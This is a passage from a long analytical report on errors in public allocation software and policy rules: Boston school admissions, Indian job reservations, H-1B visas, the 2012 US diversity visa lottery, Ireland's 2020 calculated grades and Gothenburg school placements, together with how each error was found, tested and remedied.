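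Pathak and Sönmez then took their early results to the department's staff, and the mayor's advisory committee saw part of the research. According to the minutes of its January 2013 meeting, a member said the finding matched what the committee had been hearing from parents. The department immediately recommended the order with the open seats in the middle, to avoid "an unintended consequence that is not in stated policy".

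Whether the old order was a bug depends on how one reads the 1999 policy. Boston kept the policy's literal promise, because neighbours did have priority for half the seats. But the committee had also written that the policy was meant to balance the interests of two groups of families, and the outcome was almost entirely what one group wanted. The department's own reaction supports judging the order by that purpose, in which case the fault lasted about thirteen years.

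People who agreed about the fault disagreed about the remedy. Supporters of neighbourhood schools argued that the 1999 policy required a new order. The Metropolitan Area Planning Council, a regional planning body that favoured choice, wanted to keep the old one. It warned that a stronger walk-zone priority would hurt Black and Hispanic pupils, who relied more on schools outside their walk zones. Others who favoured choice concluded that a priority with so little effect might as well be dropped. The advisory committee recommended keeping the existing order, but Superintendent Carol Johnson overruled it. She told the school committee on 13 March 2013 that the priority "does not in fact actually help students attend schools closer to home".

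The city abolished walk-zone priority for elementary and middle schools that month, changing the policy to match what the program had been doing all along. Grade 9 admissions kept both the half-and-half split and the old order, at least at first.

Most of this history comes from the researchers, who took part in it, but the minutes and Johnson's statement, which they quote, both link the decision to the research. The peer-reviewed version, *Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018), also attributes the repeal to transparency about the order.

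### A higher score and no job

Boston had no terms to distinguish a reserve that guarantees a group a minimum number of places from one that adds places to those the group wins in open competition. India's Supreme Court had named both types in 1992, in *Indra Sawhney*, its leading judgment on reserved government jobs and university places.

*Vertical reservations* set places aside for historically oppressed groups: the Scheduled Castes, the Scheduled Tribes and the Other Backward Classes (OBC). Members of these groups who earn an open place by their score don't use up one of their group's places. *Horizontal reservations* guarantee a minimum number of places to people with disabilities and, in several states, to women. Those who get in on their score count towards their group's minimum.

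The Court explained how to combine the two in 1995, in *Anil Kumar Gupta*, a case about medical colleges in the state of Uttar Pradesh. The state had filled its 112 horizontally reserved seats first and had taken 110 of them from the open places. The Court called this order wrong and told the authorities to fill the open places by merit, then each group's places, and only then check the horizontal minimums. If there were too few women, for example, the authorities were to add more, placing them in "their respective social reservation categories", and remove the same number of other candidates.

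Under the procedure that followed, a woman from a Scheduled Caste could make up a shortfall of women only among the places reserved for her own group. The women's places in the open category went to general-category women, meaning those outside the protected groups, unless a woman from a protected group scored high enough to win an open place without any reservation.

Sönmez and Yenmez (2021), in *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary?*, show how this can affect an example with five applicants and three jobs. Two jobs are open, one of them with a guarantee for women, and the third is reserved for an applicant from a Scheduled Caste. The names are invented, and the applicants are listed in order of score.

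| Applicant | Category | Result under the 1995 rule | Result if every woman can compete for the women's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arjun | General | Open job | Open job |
| Vikram | General | No job | No job |
| Mohan | Scheduled Caste | Scheduled Caste job | Scheduled Caste job |
| Sunita | Scheduled Caste | No job | Open job for a woman |
| Priya | General | Open job for a woman | No job |

Vikram loses out in both cases because the guarantee for women is working as intended. But under the 1995 rule Sunita also loses out, to Priya, who has a lower score and comes from a more privileged group. Indian applicants are free not to declare their caste, and Sunita could have had Priya's job by not declaring hers. Concealment doesn't always work, because officials can often infer caste from a surname or a diploma. Sönmez and Yenmez report that in parts of India authorities commonly used such information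 to keep women like Sunita out of the open places.

Unlike Boston's families, these applicants could often see what had happened to them, because they knew their own marks and could learn each category's cut-off. Many sued. Sönmez and Yenmez found 2,067 cases in the Supreme Court and the High Courts by June 2021 by searching for the phrase "horizontal reservation", which must also have turned up disputes about other matters. The High Courts of Rajasthan, Bombay, Uttarakhand and Gujarat let women from protected groups compete for the open women's places, while those of Allahabad and Madhya Pradesh did not.

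*Saurav Yadav & Ors. v. State of Uttar Pradesh & Ors* (Justice Lalit, 2020), the case that settled the matter, arose from a 2013 recruitment of 41,610 police constables in Uttar Pradesh. In 2019 the state filled its last 188 open posts for women entirely from the general category, with a cut-off of 274.8928 marks. Sonam Tomar, an OBC candidate, scored 276.5949 but was passed over, as were 20 other OBC women before the Court who had beaten the cut-off. Yet men from protected groups who beat the open cut-off for men did get open posts.

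The state had argued for the women's side in 2016, when it told the Allahabad High Court that the open women's places should go to the women with the best scores, whatever their caste, because anything else would amount to a reservation for the upper castes. The judge called this argument "malicious and motivated". The state then followed his ruling, and four years later cited it to the Supreme Court in its own defence.

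In December 2020 the Supreme Court rejected the Allahabad view. One of the three judges, S. Ravindra Bhat, wrote that "the open category is open to all", according to SCC Online. LawFoyer's case note *Saurav Yadav & Ors. v. State of Uttar Pradesh & Ors* reports that the eligible OBC women got their appointments and that those already appointed kept theirs.

Sönmez and Yenmez had circulated the same diagnosis in March 2019, with the remedy in the last column of the table. The Gujarat High Court arrived at that remedy in August 2020, and the Supreme Court endorsed it. The two economists call this a rediscovery and don't claim that the judges relied on their work.

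Their theorem also goes a step further than the judgment. It takes four requirements that the Court had by then imposed:

1. An applicant may lose a place to someone with a lower score only if a horizontal guarantee requires it.
2. No place may stay empty while an eligible applicant wants it.
3. The authorities must meet every horizontal minimum as far as the supply of applicants allows.
4. Nobody who qualifies for an open place, including an open place for women, may use up one of their group's reserved places.

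Sönmez and Yenmez prove that exactly one rule satisfies all four of the Court's requirements, provided that nobody belongs to two horizontal groups. In such cases the authorities had no choice of procedure, although the Court had said it was leaving that choice to them.

It is less clear who made the original mistake. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that others had misread its 1995 judgment, but Sönmez and Yenmez treat the exclusion as one of that judgment's requirements. The phrase about "respective" categories can support both readings. In either case, the procedure defeated the aim of the 1992 judgment for 25 years, although the people it harmed could see what it did. Each of them could challenge only their own rejection, in a High Court that might interpret the rule either way, and only the Supreme Court could settle it for the whole country. The Supreme Court has since had to repeat its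 ruling. A Madhya Pradesh High Court (2022) order cites a second Supreme Court judgment, from December 2021, that relied on *Saurav Yadav*.

The rule still doesn't specify whether someone who belongs to two horizontal groups counts towards one guarantee or both. Suppose there are three places, with at least one for a woman and one for a person with a disability. The applicants, from the highest score down, are two men without disabilities, a disabled woman and a woman without a disability. If the disabled woman counts towards both guarantees, she and the two men get in. If she counts towards only one, the other woman takes the second man's place. Sönmez and Yenmez recommend counting such applicants towards one guarantee, partly because many job announcements already list places in a way that implies this. *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (2026) adopts the rule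 that counts them towards both, and notes that counting them towards one may achieve more affirmative action with some loss of merit.

### One change on purpose, two by accident

The American H-1B programme lets companies temporarily employ skilled foreign workers. Under a 2004 law, it offers 65,000 visas a year to all eligible applicants and another 20,000 only to those with an advanced degree from an American institution. Congress didn't specify how the immigration service should fill the two groups of visas, and by 2020 the service had used four rules. In *Immigration Lottery Design*, Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez (2025) calculated how many visas each rule would give to people with advanced degrees, using average applicant numbers from fiscal years 2013 to 2017.

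| Fiscal years | Filled first | How applicants were ranked | Visas for advanced degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Open visas | One list, by date of arrival | 38,834 |
| 2006–2008 | Reserved visas | One list, by date of arrival | 24,630 |
| 2009–2019 | Reserved visas | Two separate lotteries | 33,495 |
| 2020 | Open visas | Two separate lotteries | 38,834 |

The immigration service made the last change deliberately. After President Trump ordered reforms in 2017 to favour the most skilled or best-paid workers, it reversed the processing order for fiscal year 2020. It predicted that this would give up to 5,340 more visas to people with advanced degrees, almost exactly the difference in the table.

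The two earlier changes were larger but attracted little notice. The 2006 change reduced the number of such visas by about 14,200, and the 2009 change increased it by about 8,900. The 2009 reform was a response to a rush of couriers after more than 150,000 petitions arrived on a single day. Pathak and colleagues conclude from the official notices that both changes were made for logistical reasons and that their effect on skilled applicants may not have been widely understood. That is plausible, because in an online experiment they cite, about 40 percent of participants chose between reserve rules as if the order made no difference.

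The rule of 2006 to 2008 had the same defect as Boston's. People with advanced degrees made up 29 percent of the applicants in the calculation, so they would have received about 24,630 of the 85,000 visas without any reserve, and reserving 20,000 for them added nobody. The actual figures may have differed, because the calculation assumes that petitions for people with advanced degrees arrived no earlier or later than the rest. All four rules meet the main requirements of the law as Pathak and colleagues formalise them, but Congress is very unlikely to have intended the reserve to have no effect.

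## Official inquiries into coding errors: the 2012 US visa lottery and Ireland's 2020 grades

In the US diversity visa lottery for 2012 and Ireland's school-leaving grades for 2020, the program departed from a clear written rule, so comparing the program with the rule would have revealed the error. Such a comparison could not have revealed the fault in Boston, where the written policy never mentioned a processing order. Official records of the US and Irish cases describe what the people in charge had tested beforehand, which outside researchers can rarely find out.

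### A lottery without a draw

Each year the United States offers 50,000 diversity visas to people from countries that have sent it few immigrants. By law it must award them "strictly in a random order". The State Department selects 100,000 winners, who may then apply for the visas. For the 2012 lottery it received almost 15 million petitions. The D.C. Circuit's *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), a federal appeals court judgment on the failed draw, describes the three steps that the regulations require:

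1. As petitions arrive online over 30 days, each gets a number in the sequence for its region.
2. A computer puts each region's numbers into random order.
3. The department takes as many petitions as it needs from the top of each region's list.

The program used in 2011 left out the random ordering and took petitions in the order the database had stored them, which was almost the order in which they had arrived. As a result, 98 percent of the winners had applied on 5 or 6 October 2010, the first two days of the entry period.

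The other 2 percent won because of how the database stored petitions on its hard drives. When petitions came in too fast, it stored some of them far from the previous ones, leaving gaps that it later filled with newer petitions. Someone who applied in late October could win if their petition was stored in a gap near the front. These later dates could easily have been mistaken for signs of a real, if lopsided, draw. Ilya Smirnov, who led a lawsuit by the first winners, argued that strict order of arrival couldn't explain the results, because some regions should have reached their quotas on 5 October but had winners from the 6th. The court called this "little more than guesswork" and added that the gaps could account for those winners.

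### Replacing a program that worked

*Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (Geisel, 2011) traces how the faulty program came into use. Inspectors under Harold Geisel, the State Department's deputy inspector general, read the records and interviewed staff in the summer of 2011. For years, the office that ran the department's visa computers had used a commercial statistics program to put the entries in random order. In November 2010, around the end of the entry period, its managers decided to have a contractor write a new program.

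They wanted to bring all the petition data into one central system because they mistakenly thought the old stand-alone system let unqualified people get visas without security checks. Nobody issues visas from the selection database, and consular officers check lottery winners the same way they check other immigrants.

The contractor's tests checked only whether each region had the correct limit and whether the total number of winners was right. Any program that takes the right number of petitions from each region will pass both tests, even if it takes them alphabetically.

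The same company developed, tested and launched the program. The office had an independent team for validating software but didn't involve it. It also left out the Visa Office, whose senior officials learned of the new program only after it had failed. The contractor that ran the old program was preparing for the draw and learned of the new one only when it was time to make the selection. The department had a proven program and a contractor that knew how to use it, but nobody ran both programs and compared the results.

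The results went online on 1 May 2011. Applicants complained that almost all the winners had applied on the same two days, and the department closed the site on 5 May, by which time about 22,000 winners had seen their results. On 13 May it declared the lottery void, saying that over 90 percent of the winners had applied on the first two days. Geisel later gave a more precise figure of 98 percent.

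The fault was public for four days, about six months after the decision to write the program. Winners knew their own entry dates, and enough of them must have compared these dates to notice the fault, since no winner could have recognised it from a single result.

Smirnov and the other plaintiffs asked the courts to make the department honour the first draw. They lost in July 2011. The results of the new draw came out the next day, and most of them hadn't won. The appeals court upheld the decision a year later. It accepted that the department's software practices might have been negligent, but pointed out that restoring the winners of the first draw would be at least as unfair to the winners of the second.

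### The missing test

The department had promised applicants an equal chance whatever day they applied. If petitions arrive evenly over 30 days, two days account for 2/30 of them, or about 7 percent. Among 100,000 randomly selected winners, about 6,667 should therefore come from those two days, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 160 either way. The program selected about 98,000 winners from those two days.

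A tester could have detected the error from a sample of ten winners. In a fair lottery, the probability that all ten applied in the first two days is (1/15)¹⁰, or about one in 577 billion. With the faulty program, this would have happened about four times in five.

Petitions don't arrive evenly, and the gaps on the hard drives suggest there were rushes. A careful tester would therefore compare each day's share of the winners with its share of the petitions, separately for each region, since regions differ in their quotas and perhaps in when people apply. But uneven arrivals hardly affect the conclusion. Even if a third of all petitions had arrived in the first two days, ten out of ten would happen by chance only once in 59,049 samples. For 98 percent to be a normal result, about 14.7 million people would have had to apply in those two days.

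Another test, which does not require dates, is to run the program twice on the same petitions with fresh random numbers and count the people who win both times. With 15 million petitions and 100,000 winners, each petition has about a 1 in 150 chance, so the two lists should share roughly 670 names, or somewhat more if the odds differ between regions. The faulty program would have picked the same 100,000 people both times.

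Such property tests, which check a general condition on the output, would also catch faults too subtle for applicants to notice. If a program doubled the chances of people who applied in the first two days, they would make up 12.5 percent of the winners instead of 6.7 percent. Seven out of eight winners would still have applied later, so people comparing notes would probably see nothing odd, but a count of all 100,000 winners would show nearly 6,000 too many from those two days. Passing the date test wouldn't prove that a draw was random, because a program could treat every date equally and still favour applicants with surnames near the start of the alphabet.

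### Grades without exams

Ireland's coding error affected the priorities used in an allocation. Irish students finish school with the Leaving Certificate, and the Central Applications Office (CAO) uses their grades to offer college places. According to the OECD's *Implementation of Ireland's Leaving Certificate 2020-21* (2023), about 70 percent of new students in higher education are admitted on these results. In May 2020 the government postponed the exams because of the pandemic and offered students calculated grades instead. The Department of Education hired a Canadian company, Polymetrika International, to write the software, and published the results on 7 September.

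Teachers first estimated a percentage mark for each student in each subject and ranked the students in each class. Teachers are good at ranking their own students but can't know how strictly other schools mark, so the model adjusted the marks to a national standard. The Department of Education and Skills' *A Guide to the Calculated Grades Data Collection* describes the adjustment. The model predicted a spread of likely marks for each class as a group from its results in the Junior Cycle exams, which students take at the end of lower secondary school. It combined this prediction with the teachers' marks and past national results, without changing the order of students within the class.

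The Junior Cycle score was meant to include Irish, English and maths, plus each student's best two other subjects. One line of code, out of about 50,000, selected the weakest two instead.

An invented example with two classes shows what this could do. For simplicity, all five subjects count equally.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Average in Irish, English and maths | 70 | 70 |
| Average in the two strongest other subjects | 90 | 80 |
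| Average in the two weakest other subjects | 50 | 70 |
| Intended score | 78 | 74 |
| Score with the coding error | 62 | 70 |

Class A should score four points higher than Class B, but the error makes it score eight points lower. A model that compares classes by these scores will predict grades that are too low for Class A and too high for Class B. This would explain why the error lowered some grades and raised others, even though it lowered every class's Junior Cycle score.

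### Why the results looked plausible

Because the error worked at class level and did not change the ranking, no student could find it by comparing grades with a classmate. The Junior Cycle score was also only one input alongside the teachers' marks, which remained the core of the model and gained weight on 1 September, when the government removed each school's past exam results. Students who do well in their best subjects also tend to do fairly well in their worst ones, so even the wrong score would have separated strong classes from weak ones most of the time. A grade that differed from the teacher's estimate did not prove there was an error either, because the model was meant to adjust those estimates.

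The national totals did not reveal the error either. The department planned to adjust the model wherever the spread of grades in a subject strayed too far from past years, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in a total. The average result in 2020 was also the best on record, so a student could lose a grade to the error without the overall results looking low. The OECD reports that 9.2 percent of higher-level grades were the top grade, compared with 5.9 percent in 2019.

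Before publication, the Department of Education and Skills had checked that schools' data arrived correctly and moved correctly from one stage to the next, education minister Norma Foley said in a written answer to the Oireachtas (2020), Ireland's parliament. Officials had also reviewed the distribution of results in each subject and compared the results by gender and by schools' social background with those of earlier years. On results day, the department told students in *Leaving Certificate 2020* (2020) that the model showed no bias against disadvantaged schools and that the attainment gap had narrowed. Those claims may well have been true, but they were not evidence that the program had picked the right subjects.

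A standardisation group, a programme board, an independent steering committee and an external reviewer all had a role in oversight, and the Educational Research Centre verified the data. Yet none of the checks Foley described involved working out a Junior Cycle score by hand and comparing it with the program's. Doing this for one student with different marks in different subjects would have exposed the error. A tester could also have raised that student's mark in their best optional subject and rerun the program. The score should have gone up, but the faulty line would have left it unchanged.

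Aisling Ryan and Pierce Ryan, two doctoral researchers at University College Cork, argued in *Government must learn the lessons of the Leaving Cert calculated grades debacle* that ordinary code review, in which a programmer who didn't write the code reads it, should have caught the errors. They also called for the department to publish its correspondence with the contractor about such reviews. When a member of parliament asked whether anyone had tested the code after its last changes, Foley replied that Polymetrika had developed it "on an iterative basis" but didn't answer the question (Oireachtas, *State Examinations*, 2020).

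Officials blamed a shortage of time and experts. The Journal's *Dept of Education officials say it was 'impossible' to get staff* reports that the department's chief inspector, Harold Hislop, told a parliamentary committee that other countries' grading projects were "hoovering up the international expertise". The department had only four months to replace a national exam, and specialists in educational statistics were scarce. But that excuse is weaker for this mistake, because adding up five exam results takes no special expertise.

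### Who found the three errors

The contractor, the department and an outside reviewer each found one error. All three concerned the way the program handled Junior Cycle results.

| What the rule required | What the program did | Who found it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use each student's two best optional subjects | Used the two weakest | Polymetrika | Reported on 22 September |
| Ignore Civic, Social and Political Education | Included it | Department staff | By 30 September |
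| Use a national average for a missing core subject | Used the student's next best subject | Educational Testing Service (ETS) | Reported on 3 October |

Polymetrika reported the first error 15 days after the results came out. The timeline in the Oireachtas' *State Examinations* (2020) records only that the company had noticed an "inconsistency in how the data in the Calculated Grades model was performing". Foley learned of the error on 23 September, the day the CAO sent out its second round of college offers. The public didn't hear about it until a week later, a delay that Ryan and Ryan criticised.

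Department staff found the second error while dealing with the first, and it had a negligible effect on the results. The Department of Education and Skills' *Statement from the Minister for Education Norma Foley TD* of 30 September announced both and said that further checks had identified "no further errors in the coding". Three days later ETS, an American testing organisation hired by the department for a second opinion, reported the third. ETS also found that the program treated marks of 99 percent and above, and of 1 percent and below, slightly differently from the published description, with no meaningful effect on grades.

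The department's reassurance was premature, even though the people who gave it had just spent a week looking at that part of the code. They may have missed the third error because it affected only students who hadn't taken all three core subjects. Any test that used a typical student would not have revealed it.

Students had little chance of finding any of this themselves. From 14 September they could compare their teachers' estimates with their calculated marks, but they couldn't see the Junior Cycle score for their class. The free appeals process, which closed to applications on 16 September, covered mistakes in handling an individual student's data but not the model. If Polymetrika hadn't noticed and reported the inconsistency, the error would probably have stayed hidden for much longer.

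It is less clear whether ETS found every error. Foley told the Oireachtas that ETS had audited a sample of the code, using its own judgement about which parts mattered most. Dalton Tattan, a senior department official, said that the errors were all in one small and particularly complex section. That section may have been the worst part of the program, or people may have searched it hardest after finding a mistake there. The discrepancy with very high and low marks was in another part of the calculation, so at least one mismatch existed elsewhere, though it did no harm.

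### Correcting grades in one direction

The Department of Education and Skills corrected the code and reran the data for all students. Its *Statement from the Minister for Education Norma Foley TD* (3 October 2020) announced 6,870 higher grades for 6,100 students, about one in ten of those with calculated grades. At least one student benefited in 614 of the 741 schools and other exam centres. Nearly 89 percent of the 6,100 students went up by one grade in a single subject.

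The error had also given some students grades that were too high, and the department let them keep these. According to the Journal's *Students mistakenly awarded higher grades may have 'squeezed out' others from college* (2020), Foley didn't give parliament an exact number of these students but said it might be similar to the number whose grades were too low, which she then put at 6,500.

Upgraded students who now qualified for a better course were to receive an offer or a deferred place. On 8 October, 16 days after the contractor's warning, 485 of these students received new offers, and Foley told the Oireachtas (2020) that all of them could start that academic year.

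But this didn't help students who had the right grades and lost a place to someone whose grades were too high. Suppose Aoife and Brian are competing for the last place on a course. Aoife has 500 points, which is correct. Brian has 510 but should have 490, so he gets the place. Correcting the error doesn't raise Aoife's grades, so she gets no new offer, because those were promised only to students whose own grades had been too low. Foley accepted that it was "very possible" that some students had got places they wouldn't otherwise have got. Tattan later told the committee that finding the students they had displaced would require a full rerun of the process, which the department had considered and rejected.

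There was a case for leaving the high grades alone. By the time the Irish department knew about the error, students had already accepted college places based on their grades, and taking these away would have punished people who had done nothing wrong. The State Department's position was easier because lottery winners had seen their results but hadn't yet received visas. Still, the Irish decision shifted part of the harm to students like Aoife, and nobody has counted how many there were.

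### What the inquiries could establish

In both cases, the main strength of the official records is that they cover the process. Geisel's inspectors could ask the people who wrote the visa program what they had tested, whereas the researchers who studied Boston had to infer from documents and old debates what anyone had known about the processing order. Official records also give exact dates, which show how long a fault lasted and how quickly the authorities responded.

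Official inquiries are less reliable on causes and effects. Geisel described a coding error that produced a "nonrandom rank-ordering" but didn't explain the mechanism. The former director of the responsible office explained it in sworn statements in the lawsuit. An earlier inspection of the same office, published in the month the lottery failed, had criticised its failure to follow technology management standards. That was a fair warning about the office's working methods, but no one could have learned from it that this particular program didn't randomise.

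Ireland's record is weaker because most of it comes from the department that made the mistake. On 3 October 2020 Foley announced an independent review of the whole process, including its design and oversight. In January 2021 she cited the unfinished review as a reason to withhold further details of the model, telling the Oireachtas (2021) that releasing them early could prejudice the review's outcome. Outsiders could have used those details to look for errors themselves. Three months later, the department was still taking legal advice on how the review might affect court cases about the grades, according to another answer to the Oireachtas (2021).

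Inquiries also tend to start after a failure has become public, so they are subject to the same selection effect as any list of known bugs. Geisel had reason to examine the 2012 lottery because applicants had complained about it. He wrote that the old program had worked successfully for years but gave no test results for those earlier draws. A small bias in them could have gone unnoticed, although a gross failure is unlikely because they used standard statistical software.

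The most useful response to this problem came in 2021, when Ireland again calculated grades from teachers' estimates. The OECD reports that ETS rebuilt the statistical model in a different programming language, and that Britain's National Foundation for Educational Research checked the code. Two programs that independently implement the same rule should give the same results, so running both on the 2020 data could expose errors in parts of the original code that ETS hadn't sampled.

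## Complaints, access to code and court cases: pupils in Gothenburg, teachers in Portugal and Italy

Inspectors could demand the State Department's records after the visa lottery failed. Families and teachers who suspect that a program has treated them wrongly usually have only a single result, and have to complain or sue to learn more. In the Swedish city of Gothenburg, parents spotted strange school placements within hours, but no court examined the program. Portuguese teachers got a faulty ranking formula corrected within weeks. An Italian union won access to the source code of a program that had sent teachers to distant provinces, but people still disagree about how many of those moves were due to faults in the program.

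### Schools across the river

On 30 April 2020, Gothenburg published the first school placements it had made with an algorithm. Administrators had previously made them by hand with spreadsheets. Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher with a background in law, expected her son to move to the school that had taken the children from his primary school for over a decade, but he got a different one. Her chapter in *Algorithmic Rule*, edited by Vinge and Fjaestad (2025), describes the phone calls that evening. The program had split her son's class among eight schools, and four children from one block had places at four different schools.

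About a hundred children from Majorna, a district near the centre, were to attend school in Lindholmen, across the city's large river. The journey took a tram, a bus and a boat, although the two places look close on a map.

The program measured distance in a straight line, although the city's rules defined it as the length of the route a child would walk or cycle. In the same rules, the city promised every pupil a school within a certain distance of home. The city's statement *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (Göteborgs Stad, 2020) gives the limits as about two kilometres up to year 3, four in years 4 to 6 and eight in years 7 to 9.

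Distance also helps decide who gets into a full school. Under the Swedish Education Act, children go to the school their parents ask for unless this would deprive another child of a place near home. Kronblad reports that, under Swedish case law, a city that ranks children by distance must measure the walking or cycling route.

In most neighbourhoods, the school nearest in a straight line is usually also the nearest on foot. The two measures can pick different schools where a river, railway or motorway blocks the direct route. A tester who tried the program on a few ordinary addresses could easily have found nothing wrong.

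### How one wrong distance moves three children

An invented example shows how the error spreads. Quay and Hill are schools on the south bank of a river, and Dock is on the north bank. Each school has one place, which goes to the applicant who lives closest. Nils lives on the north bank and ranks Quay first and Dock second. Elsa and Maja live on the south bank. Elsa ranks Quay first and Hill second, and Maja lists only Hill.

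| School | Applicant | Straight line | Walking route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quay | Nils | 0.9 km | 7.0 km |
| Quay | Elsa | 1.2 km | 1.5 km |
| Hill | Elsa | 2.0 km | 2.4 km |
| Hill | Maja | 2.5 km | 2.9 km |

With walking distances, Elsa gets Quay, Maja gets Hill and Nils gets Dock, so everyone stays on their own side of the river. With straight-line distances, Nils takes Elsa's place at Quay, Elsa takes Maja's place at Hill, and Maja has to go to Dock, nine kilometres away on foot.

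Maja's parents would probably look for the mistake at Hill and find none, since Elsa lives closer to Hill by either measure. The mistake happened at Quay, where Maja never applied. In an article for FEPS, the think tank that published the book, Kronblad points out that a child's placement "may depend on another faulty decision five steps down the chain".

The example also shows why the damage is hard to repair afterwards. Suppose the city offers a new school to every older pupil who has to travel more than eight kilometres. Maja qualifies, but Elsa, who lost her first choice to the same error, doesn't, because Hill is only 2.4 kilometres from her home. Giving her a place at Quay would mean taking it away from Nils or finding an extra one.

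Gothenburg began a repair of this kind in May 2020, when it started sending new offers to about 70 pupils due to start year 4 who had been given a school they hadn't asked for that was too far away. Göteborgs Stad said it had also looked for such pupils among families who hadn't appealed, and that no child would lose a place they wanted to keep. In early summer, according to Kronblad, the school authority admitted that it had ignored its own eight-kilometre limit and offered to help the 450 children placed further away than that. However, Göteborgs Stad's *Grundskoleförvaltningen är klar med ansökningar om skolbyte* reports that many schools were full and that some families who had asked to change schools would get no new offer.

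### How many children did it affect?

The round covered about 12,000 pupils. The city's preliminary figures show a sharp fall in the share who got what they asked for.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Got their first choice | 88% | 78% |
| Got one of their choices | 96% | 87% |
| Got none of their choices | 4% | 13% |

About 875 families appealed, and about 2,500 applied to change schools. The city warned that the two years were hard to compare because parents could list five schools in 2020 and only three in 2019. But a longer list should make it easier to get at least one listed school, so the change makes the rise from 4 to 13 percent look worse.

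If the 13 percent refers to the families who made a choice, it comes to about 1,400 children, but that isn't the number the error harmed. Some of them would have missed out under a correct program too, because popular schools fill up. The figure also leaves out children like Elsa, who got one of their choices but should have got a better one. The count of 450 children beyond the limit is firmer, but it includes only the most visible cases. Kronblad writes in one place that several hundred children spent their lower secondary years at schools where a lawful program would never have put them, and in another that thousands were in the wrong school.

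Rerunning the placements with walking distances would have settled the matter. Dur and colleagues did a similar rerun of Boston's admissions with a different processing order, but nobody has published one for Gothenburg.

The following year's results were much closer to normal. Göteborgs Stad's *Beslut om skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola* (2021) reports that 85 percent of pupils who had stated a choice got their first choice and 95 percent got one of their choices. This supports the view that something had gone badly wrong in 2020, but it doesn't show how much of the problem the distance measure caused, because the city had also been working to create more places.

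### What the city had checked

According to Kronblad's account of the city auditors' report, headteachers and the software's developers warned the school authority about problems, including the use of straight-line distances, before it published the placements, but the authority ignored them. It then made only a few spot checks of the results. Its rules required staff to refer any decision that went against the parents' wishes to a supervisor, but they didn't, and the official who formally made the decisions had never seen them.

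The authority did not review the placements because it feared that administrators would be tempted to change individual decisions. Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020), the city's summary of an outside review, suggests that the fear was justified. Parents, managers and politicians had all put improper pressure on case officers, although the reviewers found no pupil in their sample who had been wrongly placed because of it.

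But staff could have checked the placements without having the power to edit them. They could have counted the pupils who lived beyond the limit and held back the whole list if the number was too high. They would have needed walking distances from a separate map service, because with the program's own distances, Maja's nine-kilometre journey to Dock would have looked like three or four kilometres and passed.

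The city publicly confirmed the fault almost a year after the complaints. Göteborgs Stad's *Skolval 2020* (2020) announced in August that the first review, an internal audit, was complete. The announcement included an apology from the director and a plan to reorganise the authority, follow the Education Act more closely and plan school capacity better. An outside review in December criticised instructions that changed during the work and the lack of a proper system for handling cases. The city's announcements of the two reviews discuss management at length but don't mention how the program measured distance.

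The city's elected auditors reported on 17 March 2021, ten and a half months after the placements. Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021) records that they gave the school committee an *anmärkning*, their most serious grade of criticism. According to Kronblad, they confirmed that the program had used straight lines. They also found that it had used wrong addresses for some schools and had given too little weight to parents' preferences.

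Kronblad considers the use of straight-line distances the main error, and the placements across the river fit that explanation well. But the other two errors could also have changed many children's placements. A wrong address for a school, for example, makes the distance wrong for every child who applies there. Nobody can tell how much harm each error caused without rerunning the program and correcting one error at a time.

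### A claimant without the code

Kronblad sued the city in May 2020. An appeal over her son's placement could have helped only him, so she asked the Gothenburg Administrative Court to review the legality of the whole process, including the code. If she had won, the city would have had to place all the children again.

She had asked the city for the algorithm in about 20 emails, according to her article for FEPS. The city neither sent it nor formally refused, so she had no refusal to appeal. She therefore gave the court a statistical analysis of the placements and used the results to argue what the program must have done.

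In her legal case, she argued that the program had made the decisions by itself, which Swedish law didn't allow in municipalities until July 2022. She also argued that it had measured distance wrongly and neglected parents' wishes, and that these errors had spread through the city. The city answered, without offering evidence, that officials had made the decisions and the program had only supported them.

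The court put the burden of proof on Kronblad, who had to "disprove the claims of the authority" and prove that software, rather than officials, had made the placements. The court found her statistics insufficient and never asked the city for the code.

The court had a point that the statistics couldn't show who made the decisions, because the placements would be the same whether an official approved the computer's list without reading it or the computer sent them out directly. But the statistics are good evidence of how the program measured distance. If children with short walks to a school keep losing places to children who live just across the water, that is hard to explain unless the program used straight lines.

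The auditors later supplied what was missing on both questions. By then the administrative court of appeal had declined to hear Kronblad's case, and she sent the auditors' report to the Supreme Administrative Court. That court also declined, in a standard reply that gave no reasons, so no court ever decided whether the program was lawful.

The person who brings a case normally has to prove it, and a judge might well hesitate to undo 12,000 placements on the basis of one parent's statistics. Kronblad replies that Swedish courts have a duty to investigate and can shift the burden of proof when only one side has access to the evidence. This seems right for a case like hers, because she could not answer the distance question without the city's help, while the city could have answered it in an afternoon by printing the distances its program had used for a few families near the river. She also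 cites a 2024 judgment of the Supreme Administrative Court as an example of a municipality having to account for the information behind a decision, which may help later claimants.

Kronblad and two colleagues, Anna Essén and Magnus Mähring, have since argued that the program was simple enough for anyone to understand and that institutions made it opaque by avoiding, withholding and denying information. Vinge and Fjaestad's book quotes her description of this as "a white box being wrapped up in black paper". Kronblad was a parent, a litigant and a researcher in the same case, and she remarks that losing may have been the best result for her research. The auditors back up her main factual claims. Her view of the officials' motives is more open to dispute, because the disorganisation that the outside reviewers described could explain their silence as well as a wish to hide something could.

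Gothenburg's current rules are far more precise. Göteborgs Stad (2024) requires staff to measure the shortest school route on the city's own maps, leaving out major roads, and specifies deferred acceptance as the placement method. It also lowers the limit for years 7 to 9 from eight kilometres to six.

When a school has too many applicants, the rules now mostly rank them by how much further each would have to travel to an alternative school. A child who lives one kilometre from the school she wants and five from the next gets a value of four kilometres. A child who lives half a kilometre away, with another school at one kilometre, gets half a kilometre and ranks lower. Parents can check their own child's figure with a map, but they can't check the figures of the children who were ranked ahead.

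### Two scales in one formula

The Portuguese error of 2014 was simple enough for teachers to diagnose without seeing any code. That September, schools in disadvantaged areas and schools with greater autonomy hired teachers through central rankings. Half of a candidate's result was supposed to come from a professional score, which combined qualifications with years of service, and half from criteria that each school chose. The ministry's formula added the two together, although the professional score was on a scale of roughly 0 to 20 and the school's criteria were on a scale of 0 to 100.

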